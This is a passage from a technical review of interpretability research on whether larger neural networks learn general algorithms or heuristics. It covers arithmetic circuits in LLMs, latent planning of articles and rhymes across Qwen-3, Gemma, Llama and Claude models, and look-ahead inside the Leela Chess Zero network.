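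Researchers still disagree about how organised the calculation is. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads it out. Nikankin and colleagues argue that an unordered collection of rules explains most correct answers, and that Fourier features are only part of the mixture. Both teams studied GPT-J, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two accounts are not mutually exclusive, however, since some of the heuristic neurons feed later ones.

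But none of these accounts establishes a general algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries from their main experiments, and without carries a three-digit sum is just three separate one-digit sums, each easy to memorise. In a separate test of carries, they inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries one, into 347 + 231. If the units neurons also handled the carry, the answer would have moved to 582, but it moved mainly towards 572. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model handles carries elsewhere, but they did not find where, so the circuit they identified could be a set of small tables rather than part of an exact adder.

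*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that large models good at ordinary addition did poorly when the digits were replaced with unfamiliar symbols, and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. An exact procedure for addition would give the same answer in either order. The failure with new symbols is weaker evidence against an exact procedure, because a model might have one for ordinary digits but be unable to translate the symbols into those digits.

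### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Baeumel and colleagues also compared two sizes of the same model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B both answered all their carry-free test sums correctly, and digit-specific neurons turned up in both. The interventions, however, worked much less often in the larger model:

| Digit targeted | Addition, 8B | Addition, 70B | Subtraction, 8B | Subtraction, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
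| Units | 51% | 24% | 49% | 20.5% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 19.5% | 7.5% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51% | 10.5% |

Each figure is the share of 200 prompts on which only the targeted digit of the answer changed. The lower figures for the 70-billion-parameter model could mean that it has more backup routes to each digit, spreads the work over neurons the method missed, or uses an additional way of adding. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would be a change in how the model adds.

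The method also probably includes many neurons whose activity varies with the digits but contributes little to the result. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer studied belonged to one of the three digit groups, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% to reproduce most of the correct answers.

How a model splits numbers into tokens changed the circuits more visibly than its size did. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so it needs only the first digit when it starts an answer. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group in it, a tens group that shrank sharply after a few layers, and no units group. They suggest that the tens group checks for a carry. Gemma and Llama 3 8B are close in size, so when comparing models from different families, it is easy to mistake a difference caused by tokenization for one caused by scale.

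There is little sign so far that separate operations merge in larger models. Sharing can be extensive in a small network. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied a trained adder into a larger network, which reused it in learning to subtract. But in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the top 100 addition and subtraction neurons for each digit overlapped by only 9 to 20%. Nikankin and colleagues found more sharing across the four arithmetic operations, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were still unique to it.

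Anthropic's researchers did find more sharing in a larger model, though in language rather than arithmetic. They ran paragraphs and their translations through Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, and measured how many internal features were active on both versions. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the difference was especially large between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. This is evidence that a larger model can represent the same meaning more uniformly across languages. However, it comes from one pair of models, and a shared representation of meaning is very different from a shared procedure for solving problems.

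More recently, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also attributes the comparison of quantities to heuristics, with separate rules for numbers and for units.

### Where circuit comparison can mislead

Comparing circuits can reveal that two models use different methods even when both answer every question correctly. It can also show that a method has stayed the same while its parts changed, as in the Pythia models. But researchers choose the tasks by hand, and they tend to choose ones with short prompts, single-token answers and a mechanism they already know how to look for. Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks but tracked the algorithm itself only for the indirect-object task, because earlier work had described that one most fully.

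The resulting circuits are also incomplete. A circuit that keeps 80% of a model's performance may omit the part that handles unusual inputs, which are the inputs on which a heuristic and a general algorithm would differ. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching experiments. This makes the measurements cleaner, but researchers learn more about how a model succeeds than about where its method fails.

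A better test of whether size brings general algorithms would compare a small and a larger model trained on the same data. The small one would get a task right on ordinary inputs but wrong on rare ones, such as sums with long chains of carries, and the larger one would get both right. Researchers could then find out what the larger model does differently. The two Llama models come close to such a pair, but Baeumel and colleagues ran their carry tests only on the smaller one. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from both, but chose them by the heuristic each neuron implemented, not by its role in carrying. All the models compared here date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could give different results.

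## Planning ahead inside language models of different sizes

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token sometimes depends on a word that comes later. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". The article is "an" because "accountant" begins with a vowel, so a model that reliably picks the right article must already have selected the noun. A model could instead use the heuristic of always writing "a", which is right for most English nouns and fails only on those that need "an". The nouns that need "an" are therefore useful for comparing small and large models.

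Researchers speak of latent planning when an internal representation of a later word causes both that word and the text leading up to it.

### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens after the end of its input. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write intervening text that suits the word. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" could meet the first condition without the second. It might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" would not be what caused it to write "is".

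Hanna and Ameisen also argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task needs no planning. To check this on a realistic case, they repeated an earlier kind of experiment in which models continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original one did not change. The test could have missed a plan spread over earlier tokens, but the sentences gave little sign of preparation. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

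### Tracing the choice of "an"

The study covers five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Individual neurons in such models are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one neuron block. It takes the block's input h and predicts the block's output in two steps:

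features = f(W₁h + b₁)

predicted output = W₂ × features + b₂

The function f sets negative values to zero, and training determines the W's and b's. Each layer has 163,840 features, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one token. Researchers label each feature using the passages that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises.

To link these features into a circuit, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the neuron blocks with the transcoders, added back the transcoders' errors on the given input, and computed how much each feature directly raised the other features and the score of the next token. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has on them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit for the financial-records sentence contains features for "accountant", which activate features that raise the score of "an".

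The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% right, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the "an" cases in which the model wrote "an".

| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Planning features active on "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
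| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | over 80% | none, always "a" | very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | over 80% | partial, rising with size | many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | over 80% | over 80% | many, whether right or wrong |

The smaller models could often work out the answer but did not make the earlier word agree with it. This is clearest in a second task, with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". The smallest models mostly wrote "are". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more wrote "is" every time it was correct.

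Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features cause the choice of article by changing them directly. Setting these features to zero on sentences that a model had completed correctly lowered the probability of the right article, but only where that article was "an". Multiplying them by five on sentences the model had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an". This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

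The "accountant" feature might also raise the score of "an" directly, with no intermediate step, because the two words often occur together. But the interventions had much weaker effects when the researchers froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained, which suggests that the "say an" features matter. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, though this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", which involved the same kind of features.

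The pattern did not hold in every language. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no model correctly chose the feminine "la" more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features. They suggest that Qwen-3 may be weak in languages other than English and Chinese. In a small test on ten Chinese sentences, swapping planning features changed the measure word (a word like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread") as intended in 20% of cases at the low end of the size range and 52% at the high end.

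### Rhyming without preparing the line

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead, because the writer can choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing". The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as rhymes.

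The circuits suggest that the model works out the rhyme late, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "close to the end of a line of poetry" become active. They cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

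They then tested both conditions by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of couplets, which is reasonable evidence of forward planning given how often they rhyme at all. The steering did not make the words before the rhyme lead up to it better, which backward planning also requires. With the steering still on, a model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether it was finishing its steered line or its original one.

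A few circuits in the larger models looked more promising as evidence of planning. They contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted features of this kind while the models continued children's stories that gave no particular reason to use the word. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the boosted word, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and prepared for it. The researchers judged by hand whether an output prepared for the word, and the results depended on how strongly they boosted the feature.

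### The rabbit in Claude's couplet

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model can plan the end of a line of verse before writing it. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a differently constructed line ending in "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

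This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions at a much longer range than anything they found in Qwen-3. But the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude does not always plan. Claude is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same poem task to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, and found that it improvised. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

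Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards rhymes with "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain".

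To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model guess the missing word. All the models guessed a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, and in most models, lines written under steering did about as well. This test is easier than Hanna and Ameisen's because a line can pass even if only its last two or three words lead up to the rhyme. For example, "sun and" strongly suggests "rain". In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information affected the output mainly towards the end of the line.

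Maar and colleagues also found a large difference between planning a rhyme and planning a particular word. Steering towards either "night" or "light" changed the chance of getting the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in the larger Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, which would fit the difference between these models and Claude.

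### Information that is present but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where in the text a rhyme plan forms. They used probes and activation patching to compare three families of open models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The probes were trained to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui compared them with probes trained on activations one token later, at the start of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line-break probes were 11 points more accurate at one billion parameters and 38 points more accurate at 27 billion. In the other two families, they were clearly more accurate only in the largest models. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal comes from the requirements of the couplet.

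Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took a first line such as "She wandered home alone into the dark," and replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "night". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with "night" instead of "dark". This table shows the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at once:

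| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3 27B is the only model whose rhymes depend on information at the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme, but at around layer 30 control moves to the line break. Five attention heads carry out most of this transfer. In the other models, the rhyme depends on the last word throughout. These models could simply be using that word (e.g. "night") when the rhyme is due, so an effect at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than an effect at the line break.

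Size alone does not explain the difference. Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B but does not use the line break, whereas Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B there. Ma and Rui do not establish why Gemma-3 27B differs. They used only five pairs of prompts, and they note that activations inserted at the line break might have an effect that the model's own activations there do not. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break in Gemma3 27B, it could still plan its rhymes. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word of the first line, so the line break is one of two positions the model can use to plan.

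### What grew with size

The Qwen-3 models do not seem to acquire a new mechanism for choosing "an" as they grow from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Amplifying the existing planning features made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models favour "an", so the links from noun to article were already in place. The 14-billion-parameter model activated its planning features more reliably and was better at overriding a common word, since nearly all the improvement was on "an" and "is". Removing planning features did no harm when the right word was "a", which suggests that even this model writes "a" largely by default. The amplification test cannot show whether the larger model has stronger features or a weaker default, because multiplying the features by five could make up for weak features or overcome a strong default. Either way, the larger model adds an exception to the heuristic instead of discarding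 it, much as BERT built on word overlap.

The prompt may affect how strong the default is. Steering shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, including some with only a billion parameters. Their prompts first showed the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have made "an" easier to produce. The tests also differed, because Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the choice, and Hanna and Ameisen measured how often models chose correctly without steering. A small model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

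In the clearest cases, the model also plans only one or two words ahead. In "an accountant" and "is 1", the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects, and in "in the night" it comes two words after. When Claude wrote a couplet, it planned across a whole line and had two candidate endings active at once, which is closer to search. But the Anthropic researchers did not show that Claude compared the lines those endings would lead to. Evidence of look-ahead in chess networks is stronger in this respect, because the future moves are well defined.

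The separate abilities also don't seem to share a single planning process. The attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe Qwen-3 as learning to plan piecemeal, starting with common and important tasks and using a different circuit for each.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because backward planning is hard to learn, and each task needs its own way of preparing for the chosen word. Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies it before the model has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it has written itself, might encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. Their instruction-tuned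 models chose between "is" and "are" more accurately than the versions without that tuning, but chose between "a" and "an" slightly less accurately. Nainani and Watts found that instruction tuning refined planning that Gemma-2-2B already had.

Qwen-3 14B is small compared with current systems, and researchers have few open transcoders for larger models. Most evidence about the largest systems therefore comes from their behaviour, including how well they solve problems without writing out the steps.

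## Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess suits this question because researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network. A strong chess engine can give the best move in a position, the best reply and the best move after that. Researchers also know what look-ahead involves, because people have written chess programs that do it.

Memorisation cannot explain strong play, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on about 530 million positions from ten million human games. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their test puzzles appeared in the training data. Heuristics could still explain a lot of strong play, since a network can judge forks, captures and king safety from the current board.

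### The network and the puzzles

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses this output to explore lines of play, and the program plays the move the search visited most often. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. In one forward pass, it gives a probability for every legal move. It has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. On the chess site Lichess, a bot that uses a slightly smaller version without search has reached ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

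Leela's training rewards look-ahead. In each training position, the network learns to match the moves that the full program's search favoured, so it has to predict the result of a search without running one.

The network is also fairly easy to examine, because its tokens are the squares of the board and it scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

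Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which the best move is hard to find without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. In one example, White gives away a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

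They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%, or in which Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

### Three tests for look-ahead

The first test used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that turned the winning move into a bad one. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the winning move, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p.

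In the early layers, the changed square mattered most, as expected, because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because Leela uses it to score that move. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move unexpectedly became important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. In the example, Leela's decision to put the knight on g6 therefore depends on information stored at h4, where the rook will land.

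Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move's square. They patched the attention heads one at a time, and one head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights (about 1.5 million across the whole network), one for each ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. The researchers set to zero the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

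Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. In 78 of Leela's 360 heads, attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. If a rook lands on h4, for example, the rook heads can no longer compute what it would attack from there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles whose best line continued past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

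The third test was the probe that predicts the third move with 92% accuracy. It copies how the layer-12 head computes attention weights. Given the first move's landing square, it scores the other squares as candidates for the third move's landing square, then predicts the square the piece will come from. The probe's accuracy peaked after layer 12.

The tests agree mainly on puzzles that involve sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured the piece that had just moved there. In the other selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the single attention weight mattered less than removing the other 4,095. In a discussion of the results, Jenner adds that these mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much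 of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied similar tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe also predicted the seventh move's landing square better than a probe on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. The layer-12 head mattered for these later moves too. Cruz suggests that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, and that the seventh is close to the limit of its look-ahead.

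Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that different heads matter for different types:

| Where the moves land | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|
| First and second on one square, third elsewhere | The layer-12 head |
| All three on one square | Two heads in layer 11 |
| Second on a different square from the first, third on the second's square or a new one | No single head has a strong effect |

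Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. These differences suggest that Leela has several specialised look-ahead procedures, perhaps with some shared parts. One might expect a single general procedure to use the same parts whichever squares are involved.

To test whether Leela also searches, Cruz used 609 puzzles with an alternative line, and reports that the network considers more than one line. Corrupting the squares relevant to one line often made Leela choose the other. This suggests that information about both lines affects its choice, but it is weaker evidence that Leela compares where the lines lead. A network that used separate heuristics to score the first move of each line might also switch when the corruption lowered one move's score.

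Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but points out that a network could instead follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, use a heuristic to choose a safe-looking move. Jenner also doubts that anyone could redirect whatever kind of search Leela does toward a different goal.

### Calculation or long patterns

One reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that Leela might recognise patterns that span several moves, without looking ahead at all. In the knight example, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when three conditions hold:

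- The enemy king is on h8.
- A queen or bishop covers g8.
- A rook can reach the h-file.

With more training, a network that relies on patterns could learn exceptions. For instance, the sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. A network that had learned these exceptions would need information about h4 to choose the knight move, so patching h4 would disrupt it. A probe might find the rook move there too. The critic concludes that these tests cannot distinguish patterns from look-ahead, even in principle.

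The two explanations lead to different predictions about new situations. A network that works through the moves should account for a bishop blocking the mate even if no similar block occurred in its training, while one that relies on patterns would need examples of that block. Jenner replies that there is a continuum between the two. A network might learn to handle blocked rook mates only on h4, along the whole h-file, or anywhere on the board, or it might learn to handle blocked bishop mates as well. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle and argues that it uses some of the same attention heads to process future moves in many different positions.

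In September 2024, the critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are designed to be surprising and look unlike positions from ordinary games. The critic collected 193,704 problems and confirmed 54,424 of them with a chess engine under normal rules. Of these, 1,895 had exactly one winning move, and Leela chose it in slightly more than half of those 1,895 problems.

A player who found these wins by calculation should do better on short mates than long ones and become confident after finding the mate. Leela did better on the longer mates. Its estimate of White's chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. When White had far less material, the average estimate fell to zero, even though White was winning and Leela had chosen the winning move. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation does not account for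 a substantial part of Leela's success, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute.

The result on mate length is hard to interpret. The critic suggests that short problems may have more surprising first moves, because their composers have fewer later moves to make clever. If so, short problems could be harder for reasons unrelated to how far ahead the solver must look. The low estimates of the chance of winning are stronger evidence, because a network that had found a forced mate should not rate the position as lost.

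Jenner replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for Leela to calculate, and that it might have found the first move because the move looked natural, without working out the winning line. Jenner and colleagues had tried to prevent this in their own data by removing puzzles that the small network could solve. But Jenner accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

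The critic also argued that a true algorithm should reduce the amount of knowledge a network has to store. A pattern-recogniser improves by storing more patterns, but a search procedure can work out answers it has never stored. The critic would therefore expect the network to discard much of its stored knowledge at some point in training, as networks do when they grok small tasks, and sees no sign of this in Leela. Jenner also expects that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, but does not see why there should be a point at which the network discards much of it. In Jenner's view, the extremes are a lookup table and a brute-force search with no heuristics, and Leela is far from both.

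The argument is strongest for tasks such as modular addition, where an exact rule makes stored answers useless. A chess search still benefits from heuristics about which moves to try and how to judge positions, so a network that learned to look ahead could keep most of its heuristics, much as BERT kept those based on word overlap.

The critic proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one type of mate out of the checkmate training. The network would still learn to play the moves that lead to that mate. If it could look ahead, it should follow those moves and recognise the checkmate at the end, whereas if it relied on patterns, it should miss the checkmate. Jenner expected the network to succeed on a very narrow type of mate but was less sure about a broad one, such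 as all mates on the back rank. The parts of the network that choose moves and predict checkmates might also share enough computation to succeed without look-ahead.

### Solutions that the last layers reject

Even if Leela looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network layer by layer. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped after a given layer, by passing that layer's activations to the part of the network that normally produces the final answer. Each layer in Leela also rescales the activations, so they kept the later layers' rescaling but zeroed out everything those layers add.

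Leela's intermediate outputs can be used to play chess. Sandmann and colleagues number the network's layers from 0 to 14. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers, the version stopped after the first layer was rated 609. The rating was 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 just before the last layer and 2,268 for the full network. Playing strength rose quickly in the early layers, slowly in the middle ones and sharply from about layer 11.

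The outputs also show the network changing its mind about a single position. In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The table gives the probabilities of that move and of two losing alternatives, a queen check and a rook move:

| Network stopped after | Knight sacrifice | Queen check | Rook move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
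| Layer 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Full network | 87.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The queen check loses the queen for nothing, but checking with the queen is often a good idea. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the sequence as a series of increasingly sophisticated chess heuristics.

Leela ended with the right move in this puzzle, but in others it preferred the right move at an intermediate layer and not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced it with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten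 puzzles.

An intermediate layer might have found the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As before, the landing square of the third move was unusually important, and removing the single weight in the layer-12 head lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore active in many positions where Leela chose the wrong move.

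To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves with hand-written measures from an older chess engine, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later layers gave more weight to safety. The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%, and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

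This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that the intervention uncovers solutions Leela has already worked out, because the intervention may simply make sacrifices more attractive, and many puzzles require one. On the general set, the intervention led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which fits this explanation. It also caused Leela to fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

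When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own search on the forgotten puzzles with its training settings, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to choose it. The positions probably never came up in training. In ordinary games, giving away a piece is usually a mistake, so a general preference for safety would be useful. The heuristic therefore stays in the network alongside look-ahead, and it sometimes determines the move when the two conflict. The full program can find the right move with enough search, but it has to search more because the last layer favors a different one.

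### Does look-ahead grow with network size?

The small network that Jenner and colleagues used as a filter gives some indirect evidence about size. It has 390,000 parameters, and Leela is about 280 times larger. Their results were noisy and often weak until they removed the puzzles that the small network could solve, which made the signs of look-ahead much clearer. For their patching test, they also chose board changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the small network. The experiments therefore focus on what Leela can do and the small network cannot, and look-ahead seems to be part of that.

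This suggests that larger networks look ahead more, but it does not measure how much more. Jenner and colleagues never tested the small network for look-ahead. The small network might look ahead in easier puzzles, or find the right move and then reject it, as Leela does in the forgotten puzzles. The filter would count it as failing in either case.

The two networks also differ in design. The small one is a convolutional network, in which each square exchanges information only with its neighbours in each layer. Leela is a transformer, so any square can receive information from any other in a single layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the project's convolutional networks had trouble with ideas involving distant squares. The small network might miss a long rook move because it cannot easily connect the squares.

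Playing strength does increase with size. Ruoss and colleagues trained three transformers of different sizes to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong engine that uses search. They compared them with versions of Leela:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
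| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position estimates only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 steps of search | 2858 | 99.6% |

Under the usual rating formula, the 136-million-parameter network should score about 79% against the 9-million one. The 270-million one should score about 56% against the 136-million one, but it is only twice as large. Both gains could come from better heuristics, more look-ahead or a mixture of the two. These networks also evaluate each legal move in a separate forward pass, and a program outside the network compares the evaluations and picks the best move.

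Adding search to Leela raised its rating by at least 440 points, more than the 274 points gained by making the transformer thirty times larger. If Leela's forward pass already did most of what the search does, adding the search should have helped much less. Ruoss and colleagues could not fully close the gap between their networks and Stockfish, and they suggest that doing so might require new designs, better optimisation or more varied data instead of greater size.

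Other comparisons show how much a network's design matters. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested Leela's networks on 1,000 puzzles and compared the results with the published scores of the networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues. Jenner and colleagues report that the strongest Leela networks did better than the best of these, and that the version they studied roughly matched it with fewer than half as many parameters.

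In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that a transformer's chess strength depends heavily on how its attention mechanism represents the positions of squares. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that an improved design for representing these positions added more than 100 rating points to Leela. They also trained networks of three sizes to predict the moves of human players. Accuracy rose from 55.4% with 5 million parameters to 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. An earlier network with a different design reached only 55.7% without search, despite having 355 million parameters. Predicting human moves is a different task from playing well, but the result illustrates why size comparisons need to keep the design fixed.

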